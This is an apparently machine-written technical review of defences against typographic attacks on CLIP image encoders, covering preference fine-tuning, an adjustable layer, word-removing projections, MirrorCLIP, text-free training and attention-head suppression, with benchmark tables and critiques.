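Let I_new(x) and I_old(x) be the embeddings of picture x from the trained and original image encoders, and T(y) the embedding of caption y. For the new model,

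log p_new(object) − log p_new(word) = (1/τ) I_new(x) · (T(object) − T(word))

The two probabilities have the same denominator, so it cancels. The old model has the same formula with I_old(x). The text encoder stays frozen, so T doesn't change, and subtracting the old gap from the new one gives

h = (1/τ) (I_new(x) − I_old(x)) · (T(object) − T(word))

This quantity measures how far training has moved the picture's embedding in the direction that leads from the word's caption to the object's. It is zero at the start. The two losses for a picture are

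L_DPO = −log σ(βh)  and  L_IPO = (h − 1/(2β))²

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and β is a setting that the developer chooses.

Suppose the dumpling picture starts with a similarity of 0.25 to the dumpling caption and 0.27 to the clam chowder caption, and training swaps these two values. With 1/τ at its cap of 100, h = 100 × (0.02 + 0.02) = 4. At β = 1, the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.02.

Each DPO update pushes the image embedding in the direction T(object) − T(word), with a strength proportional to σ(−βh). This factor starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.018 when βh reaches 4, so the updates fade as the model moves away from the original. Cross-entropy, the loss used in PAINT, pushes the embedding towards the object's caption and away from the average of all the captions, weighted by their current probabilities. If CLIP gives the attack word a probability near 1, that average is almost the word's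 caption, and the two losses push in nearly the same direction.

Cross-entropy and DPO differ more in when they stop. Cross-entropy fades once the picture is classified correctly and confidently, while DPO fades once the embedding has moved far enough from its old position, even if the label is still wrong. If the word's caption starts 0.10 ahead, h has to pass 10 before the label changes, but the factor is already down to 0.002 at h = 6. DPO may therefore leave some of the most strongly attacked pictures uncorrected.

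IPO stops pushing h up once it reaches a target of 1/(2β). Afzali and colleagues set β to 0.01, which puts the target at 50. To reach it at CLIP's usual temperature, the gap between the two similarities would have to change by 0.5, far more than the few hundredths in the dumpling example. The target therefore probably did little to restrain training in these runs.

### A penalty for drifting on clean pictures

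Because h involves only two captions, DPO and IPO don't control what happens to the others. Training could shift probability from "clam chowder" to "ravioli" instead of "dumpling", and the loss would still fall. Afzali and colleagues also cite a result that DPO's loss responds more to changes in the dispreferred caption's probability than in the preferred caption's, with each measured as a ratio to its value under the old model. If the object's probability has doubled and the word's has halved, the loss is four times as sensitive to the word's ratio as to the object's. However, this applies only to absolute changes in the ratios, since equal percentage changes have equal effects. The lack of control over other captions seems the better reason for adding a penalty.

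The penalty is the KL divergence between the new and old models' predictions on clean pictures, multiplied by a weight λ. Defense-Prefix uses a similar term with the two models in the opposite order. The penalty here mainly discourages raising the probability of captions that were unlikely under the old model, whereas the Defense-Prefix term mainly discourages lowering the probability of likely ones. When Afzali and colleagues trained on food pictures and tested on scenes, a very large λ improved clean accuracy but lowered accuracy under attack.

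### Scores on printed words

Afzali and colleagues trained on ImageNet-100 for three epochs in batches of 512, or about 760 steps, using eight Nvidia A100 cards. The table gives per cent accuracy on eight other datasets for KTO, which had the highest average accuracy under attack. PAINT is the version Azuma and Matsui tested.

| Collection | Clean, CLIP | Clean, KTO | Attacked, CLIP | Attacked, PAINT | Attacked, KTO |
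|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 88.64 | 87.67 | 63.97 | 83.57 | 86.02 |
| OxfordPets | 87.35 | 85.41 | 58.95 | 76.53 | 81.02 |
| StanfordCars | 58.72 | 57.76 | 21.02 | 33.44 | 37.04 |
| Flowers102 | 66.32 | 59.10 | 31.32 | 54.92 | 58.00 |
| FGVCAircraft | 18.99 | 17.27 | 10.83 | 14.46 | 15.59 |
| DTD | 44.57 | 40.74 | 25.53 | 36.60 | 40.33 |
| SUN397 | 61.74 | 62.52 | 34.02 | 53.62 | 59.01 |
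| EuroSAT | 42.98 | 46.26 | 4.86 | 17.31 | 36.94 |
| Average | 58.66 | 57.09 | 31.31 | 46.31 | 51.74 |

KTO recovered about three-quarters of the accuracy that CLIP lost to the printed words, compared with 55% for PAINT and a third for Defense-Prefix. DPO averaged 49.02% accuracy under attack and IPO 51.14%. KTO lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 points on average, but by 7.2 on flowers and 3.8 on textures.

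KTO's lead over PAINT is less certain than its gain over CLIP. EuroSAT alone accounts for nearly half of the lead, which averages 3.4 points on the other seven datasets. Afzali and colleagues also copied the scores for CLIP and the rival defences from Azuma and Matsui instead of running those models again. When they did run undefended CLIP, for other experiments, it scored 61.00% on clean SUN397 images and 35.33% on attacked ones, close to the copied 61.74% and 34.02%. On Food101, however, it scored 78.88% and 51.43%, about five points below the copied 84.14% and 56.27%. The two set-ups therefore differed in some way, and the gap on Food101 is about as large as KTO's average lead over PAINT.

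The researchers couldn't reuse the published ImageNet scores, so they ran both CLIP and their own models on a version of ImageNetV2, a newer set of pictures in the same classes. KTO raised accuracy under attack from 33.23% to 50.35% and lowered clean accuracy from 54.21% to 53.17%. IPO reached only 42.75% under attack and lost 6.6 points on clean pictures.

Azuma and Matsui's program made the attacked pictures for both training and testing, so familiar lettering may again have raised the scores. In one experiment, Afzali and colleagues trained only on the food pictures in Food101. The KTO model scored 60.18% on attacked SUN397 scenes, only 2.2 points below its score on clean ones. It had evidently learned something about printed words that didn't depend on food, but the experiment doesn't show whether this applies to words in general or only to this program's lettering. Making ten attacked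 copies of each picture instead of one didn't improve the score on scenes, perhaps because the extra copies added more words in the same few styles.

### Scores on handwritten labels

An appendix gives results for three sets of photographs with real labels. The scores for CLIP, PAINT and Defense-Prefix are again copied.

| Method | Average | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
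| CLIP | 46.82 | 47.20 | 43.27 | 50.00 |
| PAINT | 55.00 | 53.60 | 53.22 | 58.18 |
| Defense-Prefix | 64.52 | 58.00 | 71.93 | 63.64 |
| DPO | 65.40 | 60.35 | 78.57 | 57.29 |
| IPO | 67.54 | 65.27 | 77.98 | 59.38 |
| KTO | 66.27 | 62.19 | 80.36 | 56.25 |

The protection carries over to handwriting, with average gains over CLIP of 19 to 21 points. But KTO leads Defense-Prefix by less than 2 points on handwriting, compared with 11 on the synthetic sets. This may be partly because retraining the encoder gives a model far more room to adapt to particular fonts than learning one token does.

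The strongest evidence for preference training on real photographs is IPO's 7-point lead over Defense-Prefix on RTA-100, which is about three standard errors. On the PAINT photographs, all three preference methods score below Defense-Prefix, and their gains over CLIP are small enough to be chance. The six new scores on Disentangling and PAINT can't be percentages of 171 and 110 photographs, respectively, but they fit totals of 168 and 96 exactly. The tests may have left out some photographs, in which case the copied scores come from slightly different sets.

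### How much of the gain comes from the preferences?

Besides changing the loss, Afzali and colleagues averaged the weights from every step of training, including the original ones, to get the final weights in all their reported results. The beginning and end of training count most in this average. The method resembles PAINT, which averages only the first and last versions. They also tested an average that gives more weight to recent steps, and the choice between the two made a difference of about one point for KTO on attacked scenes.

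A fair test of the preference loss would train a second model with cross-entropy, the same KL penalty and the same averaging, then compare accuracy. The paper compares preference losses with cross-entropy only on how far predictions on clean pictures drift from CLIP's. Models trained with the preference losses drifted less, which is useful, but a model can also drift less because it learned less. The lead over PAINT may come partly from the penalty on clean pictures, which PAINT lacks.

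A smaller problem is that Afzali and colleagues chose β and λ using experiments that trained on Food101 and tested on SUN397, which is also one of the eight test collections. They also used one random seed throughout, so we can't tell how much results vary between runs. The differences between DPO, IPO and KTO are therefore hard to interpret, especially as KTO leads on synthetic attacks and IPO on real ones. KTO does seem the safer choice when training pictures are scarce. It turns each picture into two examples, and it did best in the trials with little data, where DPO did worst.

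### An adjustable layer for objects and words

Afzali and colleagues also trained a lighter version that adds a matrix W after both encoders. It has the advantage that a user can change the strength of the defence afterwards. Any matrix can be split into a rotation, a stretch along separate directions, and another rotation, written W = UΣVᵀ. The stretch factors s_i are the diagonal entries of Σ, and the directions v_i are the columns of V. The similarity score becomes

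(1/τ) I(x)ᵀWᵀW T(y) = (1/τ) Σ_i s_i² (v_i · I(x)) (v_i · T(y))

The rotation U cancels because it turns both embeddings in the same way. Compared with the original model, a direction counts for less if s_i is below 1 and for more if s_i is above 1.

A user can adjust the layer by raising every stretch factor to a power t, so W_t = UΣᵗVᵀ and the weights in the score become s_i^(2t). At t = 0 the weights are all 1, which restores the original CLIP. At t = 1 the layer works as trained, and larger values strengthen its effect. Negative values reverse the effect, so directions that training weakened become stronger. Afzali and colleagues recommend rescaling the embeddings to length 1 when t is far from zero.

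For the toy photographs of a dog with a "mouse" note, suppose training gives both lettering directions a factor of 0.9 and leaves the others at 1. Photo A then switches from "mouse" to "dog" at t = 0.76, and Photo B, which has the more prominent note, switches at t = 4.9. At t = −4, lettering has 2.3 times its original weight, and the model firmly labels both photographs "mouse".

Afzali and colleagues varied t from −4 to 4 on attacked pictures and plotted how often the model chose the object and the printed word. As t rose, the model chose the object more often and the word less often. They also plotted the two rates against each other for a model trained with DPO, which got worse at naming objects as it got better at reading. They concluded that the layer can control this trade-off without further training, and that the concept appears to be linearly separable in CLIP's embeddings.

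The curve supports the first conclusion better than the second. Each attacked picture gets one answer, so a model that chooses the word can't also choose the object, and the two rates would trade off even if CLIP stored words and objects in completely separate directions. They could also trade off if many directions carried both, as long as the words depended on some of them a little more than the objects did. Testing separability would require varying t and measuring object recognition on pictures without text and word matching on pictures with only text. If the two were separable, weakening the lettering directions would hurt only the word matching.

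Identifying the attack word from a list of class names is also an easy form of reading. The model only has to match the image to that word more closely than to the other names, so success doesn't show that it could find a particular shop sign in an archive.

The layer can also be trained for concepts other than writing. Afzali and colleagues, who call such controls "concept knobs" in their conference slides, trained another on pictures of men and women at work, with the caption that named the wrong gender as the preferred answer. As t went from 0 to 1, the model's answers about gender reversed, and they were balanced at a point in between. A search for "an image of a police" returned two women among ten pictures with the original CLIP, five at the balanced setting and six with the reversed model. This is a single query, but it shows that intermediate values of t can be useful.

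The formula also gives a way to use the layer with less computation. A user who is classifying pictures can apply WᵀW to the prompt embeddings alone, divide each result by the length of W times the original prompt embedding, and leave the stored image embeddings as they are. The ranking of captions for each picture stays the same, because rescaling a picture's embedding changes all its scores by the same factor. In classification, the layer is therefore mathematically a change of prompts and has the same limit as any other change of prompts.

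## Removing the ability to read: learned projections and the cost to legitimate text

Before the adjustable layer, Materzyńska and colleagues had tried the blunter approach of deleting directions from CLIP's embeddings. They trained their forget-to-spell projection to keep the half of the dimensions that best identifies objects and to drop the information that identifies written words. They also measured how well the model could still read afterwards, which few other teams have done.

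### How well CLIP reads to begin with

Materzyńska and colleagues first tested undefended ViT-B/32 on pictures of single words on a plain background. For each picture, the model had to pick the matching text from 20,000 candidates. It was right for 76.38% of real English words and 61.77% of random letter strings.

CLIP has probably never seen a string such as "vfnpcd" in a captioned picture, so it must match the letters rather than a meaning. This suggested that CLIP handles spelling partly independently of meaning, and that a linear map might separate the two.

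### The two losses

Each training example has five items. Take a photograph of a dog and the word "mouse":

- the photograph
- its label as text, "an image of a dog"
- a picture of the word "mouse" on a white background
- the word "mouse" as text
- the dog photograph with "mouse" printed on it

The photographs came from ImageNet, and the words came from a list of about 200,000. The researchers held back a tenth of the words for testing. Half of the examples used nonsense strings instead of words.

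A model that sees only objects should match the clean photograph with the label, the attacked photograph with the label, and the attacked photograph with the clean one. A model that only reads should match the picture of the word with the word as text, and the attacked photograph with either of them. Each of these six pairs has its own contrastive loss, which works like the loss that trained CLIP. If O is the sum of the three object losses and S the sum of the three spelling losses, then

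L_forget = O − S + γ‖I − WWᵀ‖

L_spell = S − O + γ‖I − WWᵀ‖

Here W is the projection matrix, I is the identity matrix and γ is a weight set to 0.5. Subtracting a loss trains the model to fail at that match. The "learn to spell" version therefore keeps the written words and drops the objects. Materzyńska and colleagues tried leaving out some of the six terms, and the forget-to-spell model they chose uses all three object losses and only one spelling loss.

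### Why the projection needs the orthogonality penalty

The last term in both losses is zero when the rows of W have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Such a matrix keeps 256 directions of the embedding space and discards the rest, without stretching what it keeps. If it had 512 rows, it would only rotate the embeddings, and every similarity score would stay the same.

In the toy example with the dog and the "mouse" note, the best projection would keep the two look directions and delete the two lettering directions. CLIP would then label both photographs "dog", no matter how prominent the note was.

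The table shows the results with different terms, all in per cent. The reading columns give the share of pictures of words that the model matched to the right text from about 20,000 candidates.

| Version | ImageNet | ImageNet with added words | Reading, real words | Reading, nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended CLIP | 56.72 | 33.04 | 76.27 | 61.88 |
| Three object losses | 51.52 | 41.39 | 8.47 | 0.50 |
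| Three object losses and one spelling loss (chosen) | 50.37 | 40.62 | 1.39 | 0.09 |
| All six losses | 49.60 | 40.05 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Chosen version without the penalty | 12.89 | 9.40 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Without the penalty, the model matched an attacked photograph to its clean original only 23% of the time, compared with 98% for the chosen version and 90% for undefended CLIP. This is probably because the subtracted spelling loss rewards bad matches, and a matrix that can stretch and squash the embeddings can produce bad matches by ruining them as a whole. An image generator guided by the model without the penalty produced the same red background whatever the prompt.

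### What the chosen projection gains and loses

The chosen version raised accuracy under attack by 7.6 points but lowered clean accuracy by 6.4 points, a poor trade-off for anyone whose images seldom contain misleading words. Reading accuracy fell from 76.27% to 1.39%.

The version with no spelling loss did slightly better on both clean and attacked pictures, and it kept more of its reading ability. Pushing reading from 8.47% down towards zero brought no extra robustness. Materzyńska and colleagues chose the version with the spelling loss because they wanted to separate the two abilities as cleanly as possible, but a user who only wants a defence has reason to prefer the version without it.

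Even 1.39% is almost 300 times the rate expected from guessing among 20,000 words. With a short list of candidates, such as the names of ten shops, the model might still read fairly well, though nobody has tested this. The remaining trace of reading may also explain part of the 10 points that added words still cost the defended model. (Some of that loss must come from letters covering the object.)

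On the team's own photographs of objects with handwritten labels, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 77.2% (from 89 to 139 of 180 pictures), although the training had used only printed words. This gain is far larger than chance could explain. It is also much larger than the gain on ImageNet, perhaps because distinguishing 20 household objects takes less detail than distinguishing 1,000 classes.

The loss of detail is serious on other datasets. *CLIP in Mirror* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports an average clean accuracy of 49.50% for the projection across ten of them, compared with 61.59% for undefended CLIP. On Food101, the figures are 55.01% and 84.13%. Even under attack, the projected model does worse than undefended CLIP on food (43.41% against 57.20%), cars and aircraft. Few food photographs depend on writing, so losing the ability to read can't explain this. The projection was fitted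 to ImageNet classes, and it probably deleted directions that separate one dish from another.

The gains on handwriting are also smaller outside the team's own photographs. The projection raises CLIP's score from 50.00% to 55.45% on the PAINT photographs and from 46.70% to 57.60% on RTA-100.

### The projection that keeps only the words

The learn-to-spell projection works best with 64 dimensions. It matched 91.89% of real words and 88.15% of nonsense strings, well above undefended CLIP. Its ImageNet accuracy fell to 0.19%, about chance level.

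This improvement did not carry over to photographs. On IIIT5K, a collection of words cropped from natural images, CLIP picked the right word from a list of 1,000 for 69.43% of the pictures. The learn-to-spell projection scored 67.67% with 128 dimensions and 64.56% with 64, so the smaller version kept most of CLIP's reading ability in an eighth of the dimensions. Materzyńska and colleagues did not publish an IIIT5K score for the forget-to-spell version, so how much reading accuracy it loses on real signs is unknown.

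They also used both projections to guide VQGAN+CLIP, the image generator that Azuma and Matsui later used. They generated 1,000 pictures from real words and 1,000 from nonsense strings, and counted a picture as containing text if a text-recognition program found a large word in it that shared at least two letters with the prompt. The share of pictures with text was about 25 points higher with learn-to-spell than with ordinary CLIP, and about 29 points lower with forget-to-spell. Some of the forget-to-spell pictures still had a texture that resembled writing.

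### MirrorCLIP: comparing a picture with its reflection

Wang and colleagues' MirrorCLIP separates words from objects without training. Mirroring a picture leaves a dog recognisable but makes most words unreadable, so MirrorCLIP runs the image encoder on both the picture and its mirror image and compares the two embeddings.

On clean images from ten datasets, the two embeddings of ViT-B/32 had an average cosine similarity of 0.985. When Wang and colleagues printed wrong class names on the images, the similarity fell to 0.823, and the share of their 512 components that differed in sign rose from 7% to 24%.

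MirrorCLIP uses those sign changes as a rough marker of text. Let X be the picture's embedding and X′ the embedding of its mirror image. Let K be 1 at each position where they have the same sign and 0 elsewhere. The formulas in the paper simplify to

object features = X′ + K·X

text features = X − K·X′

with the multiplication done position by position. Suppose one position holds 0.5 in the picture and 0.3 in the mirror image. The signs agree, so the object features get 0.8 and the text features 0.2. If another position holds 0.4 and −0.1, the signs differ, and the object features get −0.1 and the text features 0.4.

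A simpler version keeps the positions where the signs agree and sets the others to zero. Its average accuracy over 13 attack sets was 45.97%, compared with 54.38% for the full formula and 37.56% for undefended CLIP. Individual positions evidently carry both kinds of information, so setting whole positions to zero is too crude.

### MirrorCLIP's scores on objects and on text

The object features raised average accuracy on the ten synthetic attack sets from 34.60% to 50.09%, and on the three sets of photographs from 47.42% to 68.69%. Clean accuracy rose slightly, from 61.59% to 61.95%. The paper seems to have swapped two of its scores for photographs. It gives 67.27% for Disentangling, which has 180 pictures, and 73.89% for the PAINT set, which has 110, but 67.27% is 74 of 110 and 73.89% is 133 of 180. A swap would not change the average.

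Wang and colleagues also tested reading by changing the prompts to the form "text of dog" and asking for the word written in each attacked picture. Average accuracy on three synthetic and three real sets was 39.32% with CLIP's ordinary embedding and 73.95% with the text features.

The table shows how completely the features divide the two jobs, in per cent.

| Features | Objects, clean pictures | Objects, attacked pictures | Written words, real photographs |
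|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary embedding | 61.59 | 37.56 | 36.38 |
| Object features | 61.95 | 54.38 | 5.29 |
| Text features | 3.53 | 0.78 | 72.51 |

As in the test of the adjustable layer, the model only had to choose from a list of class names. Much of the gain probably comes from removing the object, which would otherwise compete with the word. Wang and colleagues did not test whether the text features help on a picture of only a shop sign, where less competes with the word.

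MirrorCLIP depends on the word becoming unreadable when the image is mirrored. Wang and colleagues tested this with palindromes. The method raised accuracy under attack by 13.9 points for words such as "radar", whose letters look different when reversed. It gained only 5.3 points for "mom", "noon" and three others that look almost the same in a mirror, and on food pictures it did worse than undefended CLIP.

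When every attacked picture was flipped beforehand so that the writing was backwards, MirrorCLIP scored 50.30% and undefended CLIP 55.97%, because MirrorCLIP's reflection made the word readable again. An attacker could also write the word twice on the same note, once normally and once in mirror writing, so that both the picture and its reflection would contain a readable word. This needs no knowledge of the model, and the palindrome results suggest it would work.

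### Training on pictures without text

A developer who trains a new model can remove the text that rewards reading from the training pictures. *Less is More*, a study from Apple, started with 1.1 billion captioned pictures and used a text detector, which found text in roughly 40% of them. It compared models trained on four versions of the data: all the pictures, a random 0.7 billion of them, the 0.7 billion without text, and all the pictures with the text blurred. Every model trained for the same number of steps, about 11 billion examples in total.

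The random selection controls for the amount of data, which the comparison between OpenAI's model and the text-free CLIP from Lin and colleagues did not do.

The test set, ImageNet-Atr, consists of all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures, each with the name of an easily confused class added, such as "goose" on a duck. The researchers looked for the class that OpenAI's ViT-B/16 most often confused with the right one, but they used only 1% of the pictures, or 500. These could cover at most half of the 1,000 classes, so at least half of the attack words must have come from the fallback rule, which picks the class name with the most similar text embedding. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

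| Model and training data | ImageNet | ImageNet-Atr |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-B/16 | 68.35 | 31.65 |
| ViT-B/16, all 1.1 billion | 68.66 | 35.73 |
| ViT-B/16, random 0.7 billion | 68.18 | 35.72 |
| ViT-B/16, text blurred | 68.34 | 45.78 |
| ViT-B/16, no text | 70.77 | 68.78 |
| ViT-L/14, all 1.1 billion | 75.99 | 41.50 |
| ViT-L/14, no text | 76.29 | 74.55 |

Printed words lowered the text-free models' scores by only about 2 points, compared with 33 or more for the models trained on all the pictures. The text-free models had never seen an attacked picture, so familiarity with the fonts can't explain their smaller drop. The study did not include photographs of handwritten labels.

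Blurring helped much less. This may be because the captions of posters and book covers still repeat the words, so any letters that the detector missed help the model match images to captions. The study did not examine this.

It didn't measure the model's ability to read either. The researchers accept that the model may lose this ability and would then overlook useful text, such as the title on a book. They recommend using a separate text-recognition program to read such text.

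Lin and colleagues measured reading in their text-free CLIP only as an average similarity score, and the individual scores varied about twice as much from word to word as those of OpenAI's model. A low average doesn't prove that the model can't read, because it can still match the right word if that word scores higher than the other candidates.

### Evidence from tasks that need text

The clearest evidence of practical harm comes from BLIP, the related model that Lin and colleagues trained on different selections of three million pairs. Training on pictures without text only modestly reduced its performance on questions that require reading, but greatly reduced its ability to find pictures from captions that depend on text in the photographs. Given such a caption from the TextCaps collection, BLIP ranked the right picture first 56.3% of the time after training on a random selection and 31.8%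 after training on pictures without text. On COCO, an ordinary collection, the rate rose slightly, from 48.9% to 50.0%.

Lin and colleagues fine-tuned every version on the search task before testing it, but this did not repair the damage. The damage would therefore be serious for an archive that people search by signs and labels. Its size may differ for CLIP or with more training data, since these were BLIP models trained on only three million pairs.

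Hufe and colleagues provide the most direct recent measurement on a defended CLIP. They tested the model on IIIT5K before and after switching off attention heads with their method, Dyslexify. The table gives IIIT5K accuracy in per cent with the smaller of two word lists, and the gain on ImageNet-100 pictures with printed words.

| OpenCLIP model | Reading before | Reading after | Gain under attack, in points |
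|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 55.5 | 25.0 | 19.9 |
| ViT-L | 65.8 | 35.5 | 20.3 |
| ViT-H | 63.5 | 51.3 | 21.3 |
| ViT-G | 65.1 | 51.4 | 22.1 |
| ViT-bigG | 74.8 | 54.5 | 16.7 |

All the models lost reading ability, but the size of the loss had little relation to the robustness they gained. ViT-H gained slightly more accuracy under attack than ViT-B and lost 12 points on reading, compared with 30 for ViT-B. The search for heads to switch off uses only clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. A search that also measured reading might find a set of heads that can be switched off with less loss of reading ability.

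These scores can't be compared with those of Materzyńska and colleagues. Hufe and colleagues' undefended ViT-B scored about 29% with the larger word list, whereas OpenAI's ViT-B/32 scored 69% with 1,000 words in the earlier study. A gap that wide probably comes from different test procedures.

Some applications lose nothing when the model can no longer read text. Hufe and colleagues applied their method to a CLIP model for diagnosing skin lesions, and accuracy on clean images rose in three of four datasets. X-rays are a harder case because they often carry printed markers such as "R", which normally shows the patient's right side. A model that can't read the marker may lose information that a doctor would use.

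Dyslexify changes only the class token, but the chatbot LLaVA also uses the encoder's outputs for individual patches. A chatbot with this defence may therefore keep both its ability to read documents and its weakness to misleading words. In their paper on concept localization, Liu and colleagues report that their own changes to the encoders of several chatbots raised accuracy on questions under attack, but this doesn't show how well the same chatbots answer questions about the text itself.

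Nobody appears to have published scores on memes, packaging, rendered sentences or document questions for CLIP with Defense-Prefix, PAINT, preference fine-tuning or the forget-to-spell projection. *QuISE* used questions about text in photographs, but its defence edits the pictures given to a chatbot. The evidence for signs comes from IIIT5K, which contains single cropped words, not whole street scenes.

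### Switching a defence off for one task

Losing the ability to read text matters less if the user can restore the original model whenever a task needs it. For a stored archive, how practical this is depends on whether it requires running the image encoder again.

| Defence | Reading test | How to read text again |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompts | No score known | Use ordinary prompts |
| Defense-Prefix | Not measured | Leave out the prefix |
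| PAINT | No score known | Run the original encoder |
| Preference fine-tuning of the encoder | No score known | Run the original encoder |
| Adjustable layer | Naming the attack word from a list | Set t to 0 |
| Fine-tuning on reworded captions | No score known | Run the original encoder |
| Forget-to-spell projection | Real words fell from 76.27% to 1.39% | Use the original embeddings |
| MirrorCLIP | 5.29% with object features, 72.51% with text features | Use the text features |
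| Training without text | Similarity score only; accuracy tests on BLIP | Run a different model |
| Switched-off attention heads | IIIT5K fell by 8 to 30 points | Switch the heads on and run the encoder |

The forget-to-spell projection is reversible only if the user keeps the original 512-number embeddings, because the deleted directions cannot be recovered from the 256 numbers that remain. An archive that keeps the originals can use both projections, forget-to-spell for objects and learn-to-spell for text, without re-encoding the images.

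Unlike the adjustable layer, the projection has no intermediate settings. Its stretch factors are all close to 1 or exactly 0, and raising these to a positive power barely changes them. A user could blend the scores of the original and projected embeddings instead, but Materzyńska and colleagues did not try this.

MirrorCLIP requires two stored embeddings per picture, so using it with an existing archive means running every picture through the encoder again to get the second. The program can then calculate object or text features for each query. With PAINT and the other retrained encoders, having both kinds of feature available means storing one embedding from the new encoder and one from the old for each picture.

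Liu and colleagues propose an automatic switch for attention heads. For each selected head, they measure the strength of its output on pictures without text and record the mean μ and standard deviation σ. On a new picture with output strength φ, they suppress the head only if

(φ − μ)/σ > θ

where θ is a threshold. They report almost no loss of clean accuracy with this rule. But the heads respond to legitimate text too. Hufe and colleagues found that the most text-sensitive head in their ViT-B was also active on ordinary ImageNet pictures with watermarks or copyright tags. The switch can tell that a picture contains writing, not whether the writing is misleading, so it protects accuracy on pictures without text and does little for reading.

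Removing the writing from the picture is the easiest defence to undo, because the encoder never changes. Hufe and colleagues tested a program that detects and blurs text as a baseline. On ImageNet-100 pictures with printed words, ViT-B scored 46.9% without a defence, 66.8% with Dyslexify and 68.5% with blurring. Blurring did better than Dyslexify on all five models and changed clean accuracy by no more than 0.3 points. However, it adds a detection step for every picture, and the test used printed words, which are easier to detect than handwriting. The program could also save the words it finds so that an archive can search them.

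Switching doesn't help when a single decision needs both abilities. Two tins of the same size and colour may differ only in the word "peas" or "corn" on the label. A defence that ignores the word can't tell them apart, and ordinary CLIP will classify a tin by whatever label someone sticks on it.

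## The defences compared on robustness and clean accuracy

A user who doesn't need CLIP to read can choose a defence by its accuracy on images with and without misleading words. Azuma and Matsui compared three defences on OpenAI's ViT-B/32. Later teams tested Defense-Prefix on other encoders, most of them larger, alongside methods that switch off attention heads. The ranking depends on the encoder, the kind of writing and sometimes how the scores are averaged.

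### Three defences on one encoder

The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last column is recalculated from the scores on the three sets of photographs, with every photograph counted equally.

| Defence | Clean | Printed words | Real labels, mean of three sets | Real labels, all 1,281 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.55 | 34.59 | 46.82 | 46.9 |
| Forget-to-spell projection | 49.50 | 37.44 | 63.61 | 60.1 |
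| PAINT | 59.63 | 49.93 | 55.00 | 53.9 |
| Defense-Prefix | 60.91 | 44.20 | 64.52 | 60.3 |

Azuma and Matsui fine-tuned PAINT's image encoder on attacked images from ImageNet-100, which they also used to train the prefix, and set the mixing coefficient α to 0.35. For the projection, they applied the matrix released by Materzyńska and colleagues to the output of both encoders. That matrix was trained on 182,329 English words and all 1,000 ImageNet classes, ten times as many classes as the other defences used, but the projection still lost 12 points of clean accuracy.

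The PAINT scores probably understate what the method can do. In the rerun, PAINT increased the number of correctly classified photographs in its developers' 110-photograph test set by only nine, compared with about 45 in the original experiment, although the original used a larger encoder and an easier test. The rerun also covers only one value of α. A higher value would probably have raised accuracy on pictures with printed words and lowered it further on clean pictures.

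The prefix leads the projection by 0.9 points on the mean over the three sets of photographs. That mean weights the sets equally, so one photograph from the PAINT set counts as much as nine from RTA-100. When every photograph counts equally, the two defences are effectively tied, with 773 of 1,281 correct for the prefix and 770 for the projection.

The projection classifies ten more photographs correctly than the prefix on Disentangling, the test set from the projection's own developers. The prefix classifies nine more correctly on the PAINT set and four more on RTA-100. The pooled score is also limited, because RTA-100 makes up 78% of it.

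The prefix's lead over PAINT on real labels is more secure, at 82 photographs, or about three standard errors even if the two scores come from separate samples. PAINT leads on printed words, which lowered CLIP's accuracy by 27 points. PAINT recovered 57% of that loss, the prefix 36% and the projection 11%. Azuma and Matsui conclude that the prefix copes better with changes in the appearance of text. The scores are consistent with this, because the printed words in the test had the same kind of lettering as PAINT's training images. The conclusion may not hold for every method that retrains the encoder, since preference fine-tuning did at least as well as the prefix on RTA-100.

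The drop from clean to attacked accuracy can be a misleading measure of robustness. The projection has a smaller drop than the prefix, 12 points compared with 17, mainly because it gets more clean pictures wrong.

### How common attacks must be for a defence to pay

Whether a defence raises overall accuracy depends on how many pictures carry a misleading word. If that share is q, overall accuracy is

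(1 − q) × clean accuracy + q × accuracy under attack

A defence that loses c points on clean pictures and gains g points on attacked ones is worth having when

q > c/(c + g)

On the printed-word tests, the prefix lowers accuracy by 0.64 points on clean pictures and raises it by 9.61 points on attacked ones, so it improves overall accuracy when more than about 6% of pictures contain an attack. The threshold is 11% for PAINT and 81% for the projection. PAINT is more accurate overall than the prefix when more than about 18% of pictures contain an attack. If the attacks look more like the photographs of real labels, the prefix is more accurate at any attack rate, because it scores higher on both those photographs and the clean pictures.

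The 6% threshold is rough because the prefix's clean loss is small. The same calculation gives under 2% for the version trained at λ = 4. The formula also treats all errors as equally serious. That might be acceptable for an archive, but for a robot, picking up a knife instead of a sponge is worse than picking up the wrong sponge.

### The prefix on other encoders

Newer work compares the prefix with methods that suppress the attention heads that carry information about written text. Without changing any weights, these methods stop the chosen heads from passing information from the image patches to the class token, from which the encoder computes the embedding.

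The methods differ in how they find the heads. Dyslexify (Hufe et al., ICLR 2026) ranks heads by how much of their attention falls on text, then tries switching them off one at a time. It keeps each change that improves accuracy under attack, and stops before clean accuracy on ImageNet-100 has fallen by a full point. It switched off 8 of 144 heads in ViT-B and 26 of 576 in the much larger ViT-bigG.

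Liu and colleagues instead learn a dictionary of visual features for each head. They use a clarity score to pick heads whose features respond to pictures that have little in common except text. A second score, text attribution, measures how strongly the features depend on the part of the picture containing text.

They compared the prefix with these methods on five encoders that the OpenCLIP project trained on LAION-2B. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. The last column gives accuracy on 5,000 ImageNet photographs to which an image-editing model added words as neon signs, speech balloons, street signs, billboards, engraved plates, sculpted letters or watermarks.

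| Defence | Clean ImageNet-100 | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT photographs | Edited pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 | 57.7 |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 70.1 |
| Dyslexify, rerun | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 | 71.4 |
| Dyslexify, developers' scores | 81.0 | 68.5 | 70.7 | 72.2 | – |
| Heads chosen by clarity | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 | 75.3 |
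| Heads chosen by clarity, with automatic switch | 81.4 | 67.7 | 76.8 | 68.4 | 74.8 |
| Heads chosen by text attribution | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 | 76.7 |

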